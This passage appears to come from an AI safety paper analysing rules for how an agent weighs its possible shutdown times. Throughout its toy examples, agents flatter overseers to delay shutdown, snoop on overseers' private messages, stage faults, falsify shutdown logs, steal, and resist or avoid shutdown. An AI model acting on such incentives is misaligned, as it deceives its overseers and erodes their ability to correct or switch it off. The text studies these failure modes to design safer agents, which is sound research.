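Suppose that, in the agent's model, honest reports reassure overseers 90% of the time if the run will be long and 10% of the time if it will be short. Suppose also that flattery reassures 80% of the overseers who would otherwise have felt alarmed. The probability of reassurance then rises to 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.98 for a long run and 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 for a short one.

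| | Honest report | Flattering report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reassurance if the run will be long | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Chance of reassurance if the run will be short | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Overall chance of reassurance | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weight on the long run after reassurance | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Weight on the long run after alarm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average weight on the long run | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 2.0 | 1.8 |

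Flattery still produces reassurance nine times out of ten. But the agent knows that it flattered, so the reassurance raises its weight only from 0.5 to 0.54, while the rare alarm lowers it to 0.1. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out, and honesty scores 0.2 higher than flattery.

The other two incentives disappear as well. The agent knows that its status page only repeats the result of the coin toss, so if the coin is unrelated to the settled length, the overseers' reaction leaves its weights at 0.5 and the page adds nothing. In Exploit or Invest, the agent's present and later selves share one joint prior, so the present self values an honest announcement at 1.85 and has no reason to block it. It also has a reason not to flatter the audience before the announcement, because a flattered audience's reaction is poor evidence. After flattery, it would invest on a weight of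 0.54 nine times in ten and take the dollar otherwise, for a value of only 1.57.

The weights are uninfluenceable in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues, but only because the agent uses a false model in which it can't influence the length of the run. In the report case, the overseers' reaction determines that length. Flattered and reassured overseers allow a long run 90% of the time, so the agent's weight of 0.54 is wrong as a prediction. Records of past runs would reveal the error, since flatterers get long runs 82% of the time. A good learner would notice this and abandon the model, so its designers would have to prevent it from learning from that evidence.

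The agent might avoid a false belief by using the false model only to calculate weights and keeping accurate beliefs for everything else, as it does with fixed weights. But it then has to keep the two apart. Accurate records show that flattery reassures overseers in 99% of runs that turn out long and 50% of runs that turn out short. Suppose the agent uses those rates to update equal weights. Together, the rates and weights imply that flattery reassures overseers 74% of the time, but the agent accurately believes the figure is 90%. If it uses the 90% to predict reactions, its weight on the long run averages 0.6 after flattery, and it will give up anything just under 0.2 to flatter. To stay unriggable, it has to predict its overseers' reactions with the same false model that it uses to interpret them.

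Designers would also have to finish the model before the run starts. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the modifications. So if an overseer wants to correct a bad model halfway through, the agent has a reason to influence the correction.

Even a perfect version of this rule recovers only part of what an agent loses by using fixed weights. The agent stops investing when its overseers announce that they will switch it off tonight. But it still steals in Work or Steal, as a fixed-weight agent does, because in its model theft can't bring shutdown closer.

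### Reasons to probe the overseers

A fixed-weight agent has no reason to find out when its overseers mean to shut it down, since it would act the same either way. By Good's theorem, an agent that updates on such evidence has a reason to collect more. In Exploit or Invest, an announcement that is right 90% of the time is worth up to 0.35 to this agent. A perfect source would be worth up to 0.5, because the agent could invest in every long run and take the dollar in every short one, for a score of 2.0. The overseers' calendar or private messages might be such a source, and the rule doesn't limit the agent to what the overseers choose to share.

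An agent could also get information by provoking its overseers. Suppose it can stage a small fault, and their response will show for certain whether they mean to switch it off early. The agent scores this at 2.0 and prefers it to the ordinary announcement at 1.85. But suppose the fault also worries them and raises the chance of early shutdown from 0.5 to 0.7. The user will then earn 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = $1.60 on average, less than the $1.85 from the announcement. The agent stages the fault anyway, because it assumes the length was already settled. London and Mohseni credit a 1971 paper by Hirshleifer with showing that other people's responses to information-gathering can leave everyone worse off, and this agent's model leaves out those responses.

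The reference entry *Fully updated deference* describes a related motive in agents that are unsure about their goals. One proposal for getting an AI to accept shutdown is to have it believe that its programmers know more about its true goal than it does. Suppose the AI estimates that acting on its best guess is worth 4 and letting the programmers take over is worth 7. If those are its only options, it will defer. But if it could first learn its true goal by watching the programmers, and then pursue the goal itself, that might be worth 10. It would then prefer to learn what they know and avoid shutdown in the meantime.

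The entry adds that if a capable AI can predict how it will update, it can act as if it had already done so, without waiting for the evidence. The martingale rule implies much the same for length weights, since the agent's present weights should already include any average change it can foresee.

An agent that treats its shutdown time as settled wouldn't go as far as the AI in that entry, because it believes nothing it does can delay its shutdown. It would still want to learn what its overseers intend before its next irreversible choice. Overseers could reduce that motive by announcing their plans early and accurately, which would make further snooping less useful. In Exploit or Invest, a perfect source adds 0.5 to the score of an agent that has heard nothing, but only 0.15 to the score of one that has already heard the 90% announcement.

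## Updating on only some of the evidence, or only in part

The agent gains from flattery in the report case because the report changes the overseers' reaction, which changes the length weights. Designers could remove this incentive by letting the agent update only on evidence that it can't affect, or weaken it by moving the weights only part of the way towards what the evidence suggests.

### Evidence out of the agent's reach

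Suppose the overseers write a maintenance schedule before they switch the agent on, and 90% of the time it correctly predicts whether the run will be long or short. In Exploit or Invest, an agent that follows the schedule earns $1.85 on average, the same as it would by following an equally accurate announcement. An agent that always invests earns $1.50 on average.

The condition for using such evidence is causal. The agent may update on a piece of evidence *e* only if no chain of causes leads from any of its actions to *e*. Each possible *e* then has the same probability under every plan, and so the average weight on each length is also the same:

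average weight on *l* = sum over *e* of P(*e*) × w(*l* | *e*)

In the report case, the agent must ignore the overseers' reaction, so honesty scores 2.0 and flattery 1.8, as with fixed weights. The rule also shares a weakness with fixed weights, because an agent that conditions on the length of its run may still build a robot to resist shutdown after good news.

### Checking for a causal path

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, check for such chains with causal influence diagrams. These use squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for whatever it is trying to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may directly affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent knows something when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that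 thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a diamond. For an agent that updates on everything, the report case contains this path:

report → overseers' reaction → length weights → score

The maintenance schedule isn't on any such path, because no arrow leads to it from the agent's decisions. An earlier paper on the method, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), lists tampering with a shutdown signal among the worries that researchers had often built separate models to study.

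Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a more exact test. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if its best plan would score differently when that variable behaved as it would have after another action and the plan's other effects stayed the same. The fully updating agent flatters and scores 2.44. If its overseers reacted to flattery as they would to an honest report, it would score 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.8. The difference of 0.64 is the gain from flattery before subtracting the points the agent loses by flattering.

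A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim. Designers who draw no arrow from the agent's work to the maintenance schedule are claiming to know that the work doesn't affect how their organisation sets the schedule.

### Revised schedules and chosen records

Overseers may bring maintenance forward because the agent's work looks suspicious, or postpone it because the work is going well. The agent's conduct can therefore affect the schedule even if the agent can't edit the calendar. Locking the calendar file cuts only the direct causal link from the agent's actions to the schedule. In the general model of Farquhar and colleagues, removing the incentive to control a protected part of the world also requires cutting the links that reach it from everything else the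 agent can affect.

Even honest, useful work can affect when an agent is shut down. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that its overseers would do harm by switching it off. If a hospital's managers come to rely on an agent, they will keep postponing the maintenance window, and the latest schedule will depend on what the agent did.

An agent that uses only the original schedule misses any later revisions. Suppose overseers revise one schedule in five, and in those runs the original is no better than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, and following it in Exploit or Invest earns $1.73 instead of $1.85.

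An agent can also influence its evidence by choosing which records to read. The child described by Armstrong and colleagues couldn't change either parent's mind, but chose a career by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose an optimistic operations team writes a calendar that shows a long run 80% of the time, and a cautious finance team writes a budget that shows one 20% of the time. The agent has time to open only one. Its designers have told it to give a long run a weight of 0.9 if the record shows one and 0.1 if it doesn't. The average weight is then 0.74 if the agent opens the calendar and 0.26 if it opens the budget. If a long run is worth 2 units more than a short one and the agent scores plans by its later weights, it would give up as much as 0.96 units to read the calendar instead of the budget.

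This influence is easy to miss in a diagram with a circle for what the file contains but none for what the agent reads. An agent that knew each team's bias and updated correctly would average 0.5 either way. A simpler remedy is to give the agent every permitted record before its first decision, so that it doesn't choose which ones to read.

A rule that lets the agent update on only some of the evidence needs an explicit list of permitted records. If the rule allows anything that was already fixed when the agent started, it also allows the overseers' old private emails, which gives the agent a reason to search them. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent can look for information in harmful ways, such as by forcefully interrogating a user.

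### Losing the best evidence

Much of the best evidence about shutdown is a response to what the agent has done. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the person, who then decides whether to ask it to shut down. Because the chatbot's own conduct affects the request, under this rule the chatbot can't use the request to update its length weights. It may still obey the request, but until it does, it will plan as if the request gave it no information about timing.

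The evidence that remains may be too weak to use. Suppose the maintenance schedule in Exploit or Invest is right only 60% of the time. A prediction of a short run lowers the weight on the long run to 0.4, but investing still scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the agent invests whatever the schedule predicts, and the schedule is worth nothing to it. An honest announcement that was right 90% of the time would be worth $0.35, but the agent has to ignore it if the overseers based it partly on the agent's earlier work.

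Many messages have mixed causes. Overseers might end a run tonight both because the server lease is expiring and because they disliked yesterday's report. Under a strict rule, the agent discards the whole message. To keep the part about the lease, the agent would have to figure out what the overseers would have told it if it had written a different report.

The rule also doesn't prevent theft. In Work or Steal, the agent gives the long run the same weight whether it steals or works, so it steals.

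### Updating on a reaction without planning for it

Another option is to let the agent update on all the evidence but cut the causal path in its planning. Farquhar and colleagues do this for parts of the world they call "delicate", which are hard to write a reward for and which an agent could easily do harm by manipulating. They train the agent to count only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

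In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The redesigned agent plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent notices and takes the short path.

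An agent built like this would write its report as if nothing it wrote could change the overseers' reaction, then update on the reaction when it came. Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar design for agents whose reward function people may replace during a run. The agent plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later choices, but adopts the new one when it arrives. They find that it has no reason to prevent or cause a replacement, as long as the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. If others can see the function, however, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

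For length weights, not taking its own updating into account removes the conflict between the agent's present and later selves. In Exploit or Invest, an agent that foresaw its updating would give up 0.25 to block an honest announcement. An agent that doesn't take its updating into account gives up nothing, and still takes the dollar if the announcement is alarming.

However, it sees no value in waiting for news. It will accept one extra cent to commit to investing before the announcement, because by its present weights it would have invested anyway. It then earns $1.51 on average, when it could have earned $1.85 by waiting. It also steals in Work or Steal, because it doesn't account for the overseers' response to the theft when it plans.

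Removing an agent's incentive to influence people doesn't guarantee that it will stop influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method for removing such incentives on simulated recommendation systems whose users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Tastes drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random. Similarly, an agent that never tries to reassure its overseers may still lull them with a long series of good reports, and then update on the calm it has produced.

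### Moving the weights part of the way

The other remedy lets the agent use all its evidence but limits how far the weights move. With a fraction *k* between 0 and 1, the rule is:

new weight = starting weight + *k* × (learned weight − starting weight)

If the agent scores plans by its later weights, the results in the report case are:

| Fraction *k* | Weight after reassurance | Weight after alarm | Honest report | Flattering report |
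|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.44 |

Flattery brings a gain of 0.64 × *k* and a loss of 0.2, so it produces a net gain when *k* is above 0.2 / 0.64, or about 0.31.

No fraction is safe in general, because the threshold above which manipulation benefits the agent falls when the agent loses less by manipulating or gains more from a long run. If a single warm sentence had the same effect on the overseers and the agent lost only 0.01 by writing it, the agent would benefit at any fraction above about 0.016. If the agent still lost 0.2 by flattering them but a long run were worth 30 instead of 3, the threshold would be about 0.022.

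If an agent makes only a fraction *k* of the full update, a *k* small enough to prevent flattery may be too small for the agent to respond to an alarming announcement. In Exploit or Invest, such an announcement lowers the agent's weight on the long run to 0.5 − 0.4*k*. The agent takes the dollar only if this weight is below one third, which requires *k* to be above about 0.42. With *k* below 0.31, the agent is honest in the report case but ignores the announcement. Between 0.31 and 0.42, it flatters and still ignores the announcement. Above 0.42, it heeds the announcement but flatters. Designers could get both honesty and responsiveness only if flattery cost more than about 0.27.

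If the agent instead scores plans by its present weights and foresees its later choices, its incentive to tamper drops abruptly to zero when the fraction falls below 0.42. Below that point, its later self invests regardless of what the overseers announce, so the agent has no reason to block the announcement. Above it, its later self takes the dollar after an alarming announcement, and the agent would give up 0.25 to block that announcement, as much as it would with full updating.

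Designers also have to measure the fraction from the starting weights. Suppose the agent instead moves a quarter of the way from its current weight towards 0.9 after every reassuring message. One message takes the weight from 0.5 to 0.6, but five take it to about 0.81 and ten to about 0.88. An agent that can send many small flattering notes would end up with almost the same weight as under full updating.

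### Resetting the weights between runs

Designers could keep the weights fixed during each run and reset them afterwards using records of past shutdowns. If early shutdowns are rare, the next run starts with more weight on long runs. The agent's actions can't change the weights it is using, so within a run this is as safe as any fixed-weight design.

The agent's actions can still change the weights for the next run. Suppose the next run will start with a weight of 0.9 on being long if the log shows that this run was long, and 0.1 if it shows that this run was short. The next run will face Exploit or Invest, and the present agent thinks it is equally likely to be long or short. The present agent therefore expects $1.50 if the next run invests and $1 if it takes the dollar. If its own run is short, falsifying the log to show a long one is worth $0.50, because the next run will then invest.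 If its own run is long, there is nothing to falsify. With equal weights on the two lengths, it would give up as much as $0.25 at each length to be able to fake the log, but it still won't pay to make its own run longer.

An agent that doesn't value anything after its own shutdown has no such motive. But an agent that wants its user's bank balance to keep growing cares about later runs, and its neutrality covers only its own shutdown time. It may also have an ordinary reason to help its successors avoid shutdown.

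Even agents that don't care about later runs can end up acting to benefit them if designers select agents by performance. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. The researchers trained agents to care only about the current reward, so the agents should always have defected.

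Agents trained in the ordinary way rarely cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst-performing fifth of the agents with copies of the best-performing fifth. In large populations, the agents then often cooperated, although their rewards were the same as before. One reason is that the selection step could compare agents over a longer period than any single agent was trained to optimize for. An incentive hidden from a learner can therefore start to affect its behavior when designers change the training method.

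Krueger and colleagues also found the problem without any selection. In 10 of 30 runs, an agent using Q-learning, a standard method, kept cooperating most of the time, from a starting point the researchers had set up to make this possible. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, for a reward of −0.5, which made cooperation look about as good as defection.

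Designers who reset length weights between runs could create the same kind of selection. Suppose they keep the versions of an agent whose runs earn the most, and long runs are in fact common. A version that leaves logs suggesting long runs gives its successors weights that make them invest, so they earn more. The designers then favour versions that leave such logs, even if none of those versions cares what happens after its own run.

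A possible safeguard is to set each agent's weights from the logs of other, unconnected deployments. This resembles what Krueger and colleagues call context swapping, in which learners rotate through separate copies of an environment so that each learner's actions benefit another. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping brought cooperation down to near its normal level, though it stayed as high as 20% when there were only ten learners and selection happened at every step. Swapping didn't work in their simulation of news recommendation. Farquhar and colleagues tried it on the same simulation and found less drift in users' tastes at first but more in the end. They note that each learner eventually returns to an environment it has already shaped, so swapping only weakens the incentive. The safeguard would also do little about an agent that cares about the total across all deployments, since a log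 that looks favorable would still help a copy in another deployment.

Accurate logs can mislead designers too, because they reflect how earlier versions behaved. If past agents stole in Work or Steal, the logs show early shutdown 99% of the time, and the next version starts with a weight of only 0.01 on the long run. It still steals, as it would under any weights, and it now also turns down almost every long-term investment. If the designers then train it to stop stealing, its runs will usually be long, but its weights will stay wrong until the logs contain enough of these new runs.

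## Updating on what would have been observed under a default policy

If overseers send a shutdown notice partly because a server lease is expiring and partly because they disliked a report, an agent that updates only on evidence it can't affect has to ignore the whole notice. Counterfactual updating is meant to let the agent use the useful part. The agent sets its length weights according to what its overseers would have told it if it had followed a fixed default policy, such as always sending the honest report. It therefore takes the lease into account if the lease would have expired anyway, and ignores the complaint if the overseers would have been happy with the default report.

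### The note in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues introduce the idea with an example about an envelope. Suppose designers tell a new agent to pursue whatever goal somebody wrote on a note in the envelope an hour ago. The agent can only find out what the note says. If they tell it to pursue whatever goal the note will contain an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. To prevent this, they can tell it to pursue the goal that the note would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but that note is not evidence of what somebody else would have written.

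The same method can make any rule for learning length weights safe from the agent's influence. It uses a list of possible environments. An environment here is a complete account of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do, including how these particular overseers would react to each possible report. For each environment *m*, the agent works out which histories the default policy would have produced and what weights the ordinary learning rule would have given after each one:

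default weight on *l* in *m* = sum over histories *h′* of P(*h′* | default policy, *m*) × w(*l* | *h′*)

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It therefore averages the default weights, using the probability of each environment given its actual history *h*:

weight on *l* after *h* = sum over environments *m* of P(*m* | *h*) × default weight on *l* in *m*

The agent's conduct doesn't appear in the first formula, and in the second it affects only what the agent learns about its environment. The weights are therefore uninfluenceable in the sense defined earlier, and their expected values are the same under every plan. They are also averages of ordinary weights, so they can't be negative, unlike those from the arithmetic method.

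A learning process that is only unriggable gives weaker protection. According to the forum post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, such a process generally becomes riggable if the agent can get extra information. For example, if two parents independently decide what career to recommend, their child can't bias the answer by choosing which parent to ask, unless the child overhears both answers first. If the default is to ask the mother, only her answer counts, so overhearing both just lets the child learn it sooner.

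### Flattery with an honest default

If the default in the report case is to send the honest report, that report would reassure half of all overseers and alarm the other half. The default weight on the long run is therefore 0.9 for overseers it would reassure and 0.1 for those it would alarm. The agent's choice of report doesn't change which kind of overseer it has, so the weight averages 0.5 whichever report it sends. Honesty then scores 2.0 and flattery 1.8, as with fixed weights.

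Flattery also makes it harder to tell which kind of overseers the agent has. If it reassures 80% of the overseers whom honesty would have alarmed, as in the earlier example, seeing a reassured reaction raises the agent's weight on the long run only to 0.54. If flattery reassured every overseer, the reaction would provide no evidence and the weight would stay at 0.5.

An agent that treats its run length as already fixed arrives at the same weights, but only by using a false model. A counterfactual agent can know that flattered overseers will probably let it run longer, but it bases its weights on how they would have reacted to honesty, which its report really can't change. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can learn to estimate such facts from experience if the same stable causes operate in both the actual history and the imagined one.

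Both agents have a reason to be honest when they need information, because they learn less from the reactions of overseers they have flattered. The counterfactual agent also gains nothing by rewiring its overseers to give random answers, because those answers aren't evidence of what the overseers would have announced without the rewiring.

### The parent-advice experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a version of the career example, on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money to the north is worth 10 if the right career is banking, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 if it is medicine. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The standard agent gives the two careers equal probability until it asks a parent, then accepts the first answer it gets.

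The default policy moves the agent east three times, to the mother and then into a wall, ending the episode. The counterfactual agent therefore pursues whichever career the mother would recommend. The researchers trained both agents with Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each set-up.

| Parents' answers | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
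| Mother always says banker, father always says doctor | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both always say doctor | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Each is independently as likely to say either | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| They always agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother always says banker, the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent could also predict her answer, but it walks to her and back first because it can't give the money its full value until it has heard her. When both parents always say doctor, the standard agent avoids asking, stays undecided and takes the money. It values the money at 5 instead of 10, although the money is worth nothing to a doctor. When the answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, while the counterfactual agent walks further to ask the mother.

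These experiments test learned rewards, and no agent is shut down. The true rewards and the default policy are also both based on the assumption that the mother is right. If the father were the better judge, the standard agent would earn 5.2 in the third set-up and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. So the results show that the method can make an agent follow what it would have learned under the default policy, but not that it would have learned the right thing. Estimating the counterfactual was also easy, because the agents only had to know or find out what one parent would say.

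### Choosing the default

The default can be a policy that nobody would want the agent to follow. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to adults and later serve drinks to people who have one. It earns a reward for each drink it serves them, so it gives wristbands to everybody. The designers then make the reward depend on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. The robot now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. Checking everyone would annoy customers and lose the robot 1 point per check, but it never has to follow that policy.

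Designers still have to define the default precisely enough for the agent to work out its consequences. Armstrong and colleagues note that even "asking a parent" requires a definition of "asking" and "parent". An honest report is harder to define, especially when the agent will write hundreds of reports during a long run, about work it hasn't done yet. Designers who use fixed weights don't have to define honesty.

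A manipulative default doesn't necessarily make the agent manipulative. Suppose the designers make the flattering report the default by mistake. The agent's weight on the long run then averages 0.82 whatever it does, so honesty scores 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 3 = 2.64 and flattery scores 2.44. The agent sends the honest report, but it doesn't take its overseers' alarm seriously enough. If the honest report alarms them, the agent reasons that flattery would have reassured 80% of such overseers, and puts a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 on the long run. In Exploit or Invest, it would invest even though alarmed overseers allow a long run only 10% of the time.

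Doing nothing isn't always a safe default. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses the same choice of default for agents that lose reward when they change the world too much from some baseline. An agent that does nothing while driving on a motorway will probably crash. In the report case, overseers might be alarmed if no report arrived. If 90% of them would be, a default of sending no report gives an average weight of only 0.18 on the long run, and an agent that learned nothing more would turn down the investment.

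Lindner and colleagues also distinguish an agent that is present but inactive from one that was never deployed, since an agent's presence alone can change things. If the default is "never switched on", the overseers have no agent to judge, but the agent can still use evidence such as an expiring lease and some changes to the maintenance schedule. In the earlier example, overseers revised one schedule in five, and an agent that used only the original schedules earned $1.73 on average. Suppose half of those revisions would have happened without the agent, the agent can tell which half, and those revised schedules are right 90% of the time. Its average earnings then rise to $1.79, compared with $1.85 if it could safely use every revision.

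Designers also have to decide when the imagined history splits off from the real one. Lindner and colleagues describe baselines that start from the beginning of the run and others that restart at every step. Restarting keeps the imagined history close to the real one, but it lets the agent's past conduct affect the weights. An agent could flatter its overseers today, then base its weights on how they would react to an honest report tomorrow. If their good mood lasts, flattery again scores 2.44. The same effect would deter theft, because overseers who had just caught the agent stealing would still want to shut it down.

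Perhaps no default avoids all these problems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change, including through contact with an AI. Each either tends to cause undesirable influence or is too averse to risk.

If the designers choose a bad default and want to replace it during a run, the agent has a reason to influence the replacement. For learned rewards, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent ignore changes to its learning process when planning, as it can with changes to its reward function. The same approach to length weights would let the overseers correct the default or switch to a rule that freezes the weights at their current values.

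### Working out what didn't happen

Once an agent has sent a flattering report, it can never observe how the same overseers would have reacted to an honest one. Records of past runs may not show this either. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) explain in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* that many causal models can fit the same data and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. More data makes estimates of each outcome's probability more precise, but doesn't show which model is right.

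In the report case, the records show that honesty reassures 50% of overseers and flattery reassures 90%, but not how many overseers would be reassured by both. The 10% whom flattery alarms could all be people whom honesty would also have alarmed, all be people who would have welcomed an honest report and dislike being flattered, or be a mix of the two.

| Overseers whom flattery alarms | Weight on the long run if flattery reassures | Weight on the long run if flattery alarms |
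|---|---|---|
| Honesty would have alarmed all of them | 0.54 | 0.1 |
| Honesty would have reassured half of them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honesty would have reassured all of them | 0.46 | 0.9 |

An agent that has flattered its overseers and alarmed them could therefore justify any weight from 0.1 to 0.9. Lally and colleagues calculate the range of answers that fit the data, and find that without extra assumptions this range is often very wide or even runs from 0 to 1. The uncertainty grows over many steps. One common assumption is that an outcome would have changed only if the other action made some different outcome relatively more likely. Honesty makes alarm more likely than flattery does, so under this assumption anyone alarmed by flattery would also have been alarmed by honesty, which gives the top row of the table. The assumption seems reasonable for most overseers, but it is wrong about people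 who notice flattery and distrust it.

The average weight after flattery is 0.5 in every row, so an agent gains nothing by flattering if it chooses one of these models before it sees the reaction and sticks to it. An agent that instead picked the row most favourable to a long run after seeing each reaction would use 0.54 after reassurance and 0.9 after alarm. Its weight would average 0.58 after flattery, and it would flatter whenever it lost less than 0.16 by doing so.

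Estimating what would have been observed under the default is even harder over long runs. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that as an imagined history moves away from the observed one, the observations may no longer provide any information about it. The agent then has only a general forecast of what the default usually leads to. After a month of following its own plans, an agent might know little about what its overseers would be saying now if it had followed the default. Its weights would then stay close to their starting values, and it would behave much like a fixed-weight agent. Kazemi and colleagues restrict their models to histories that the observations still inform. This limits how good the resulting policies can be, but they still found some that were optimal or nearly optimal.

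### Theft and real warnings

Counterfactual updating doesn't make the agent more careful. If the default in Work or Steal is to work, overseers would allow a long run 99% of the time under that default, so the agent gives a long run a weight of 0.99 whether it works or steals. Working scores 1 + 99 = 100 and stealing scores 2 + 99 = 101, so the agent steals.

Changing the default doesn't help. If the default is "never switched on", the evidence leaves out how the overseers react to anything the agent does. If the default is to steal, the weight on a long run falls to 0.01 for both options, and stealing still scores 1 more. An uninfluenceable rule can't deter theft by lowering the weight on the long run, because it gives every plan the same expected weights.

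The agent also disregards warnings that its own actions caused. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with a counterfactual reward function may ignore a real update if people wouldn't have made it under the default. Suppose the agent steals, and its overseers announce that they will switch it off after its next step. They would have had no reason to announce this if the agent had worked instead, so it keeps its weight of 0.99 on a long run. Like a fixed-weight agent, it continues to make investments that will probably never pay off.

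For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method isn't useful if people want an event to give them control over the agent in the actual world. This limitation is less serious for length weights than for rewards, since the overseers can still switch the agent off. But they can no longer make it plan for an early shutdown caused by its own conduct.

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer another method for cases where people do want such control. In the concert example, staff check the ID of a random 1% of customers, and the robot's reward for serving drinks depends only on those cases. Similarly, an auditor could secretly replace 1% of the agent's reports with honest ones before the overseers read them, and the agent would plan as if each of its reports were one of the 1%. Flattery would then gain it nothing, because the overseers never see the reports that are replaced. But the agent could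 still respond to the overseers' reaction, since in those cases they are reacting to an honest report. The design depends on the agent not knowing which reports the auditor has replaced.

### Managing the news with counterfactual weights

Counterfactual updating changes the weight on each run length but not how the agent calculates expected value at that length, so the agent may still manage the news. In the status-page case, it can set up a page that reassures its overseers after heads, when a long run is worth 5, and worries them after tails, when every run is worth 1.

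Suppose the default policy is to have no such page. With the page in place, the agent learns from the overseers' reaction only how the coin landed, so its weights stay at 0.5. A fully updating agent gains 0.8 from the page by shifting its weights, and counterfactual weights remove that gain.

But if the overseers' reaction affects the real shutdown time, an agent that conditions on the length of its run still scores the page at 2.8 and doing without it at 2.0, as a fixed-weight agent does.

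This incentive disappears if the agent calculates values separately within each possible environment before averaging:

score of action *a* = sum over *m* of P(*m*) × [sum over *l* of (default weight on *l* in *m*) × E[value | *a*, *l*, *m*]]

If each environment specifies how the coin lands, a long run is worth 5 in the heads environments and 1 in the tails ones, and the score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.0, with or without the page. This works for the same reason as holding the coin's result fixed when compensating an agent for a button press. It also has the same weakness, which is that the agent's environments must include everything that affects both its shutdown time and the value of its work. If they leave out a market that the overseers are watching, for example, the agent can still gain by linking long runs to good markets.

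## What experiments with trained agents show

The calculations for each rule assume the agent follows it exactly, but a trained agent might follow a rule only roughly, or only in situations like those it trained on. Researchers have tested whether training can make agents neutral about shutdown, and how language models react to a shutdown notice. Nobody seems to have tested agents whose length weights depend on signals from overseers they can influence.

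### Rewarding variety in run length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents with a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. An agent plays the same small game many times in a row, and the more often it has already chosen a run length, the less it earns by choosing that length again. In game number *i* of the series, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

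reward = λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *N* is the number of earlier games in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers set it to 0.9.

Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in its first ten games. Choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9^5, or about 0.59, while switching to the short one multiplies it by 0.9^(−5), or about 1.69. The agent would get the most reward by alternating between the lengths, but it can't tell the games in a series apart, so the best it can do is choose at random. Dividing by *m* gives a perfect short run the same reward as a perfect long one before the discount. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward chooses all lengths equally often and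 collects as much as possible at each.

They measure these two achievements separately:

neutrality = − sum over lengths *l* of P(*l*) × log₂ P(*l*)

usefulness = sum over lengths *l* of P(*l*) × (expected coins at *l* / most possible coins at *l*)

When a run can have two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent picks each length half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. In the main test, a run on a small grid lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Agents trained with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time, scoring 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and then went for the best coin at that length, scoring 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness.

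Thorstad's objection that this kind of usefulness hides lost performance applies here. If both agents played perfectly, the ordinary agent would always collect 3 and the DReST agent would average 2.5, but both would have a usefulness of 1. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because counting total coins would favour agents that always choose the longer run.

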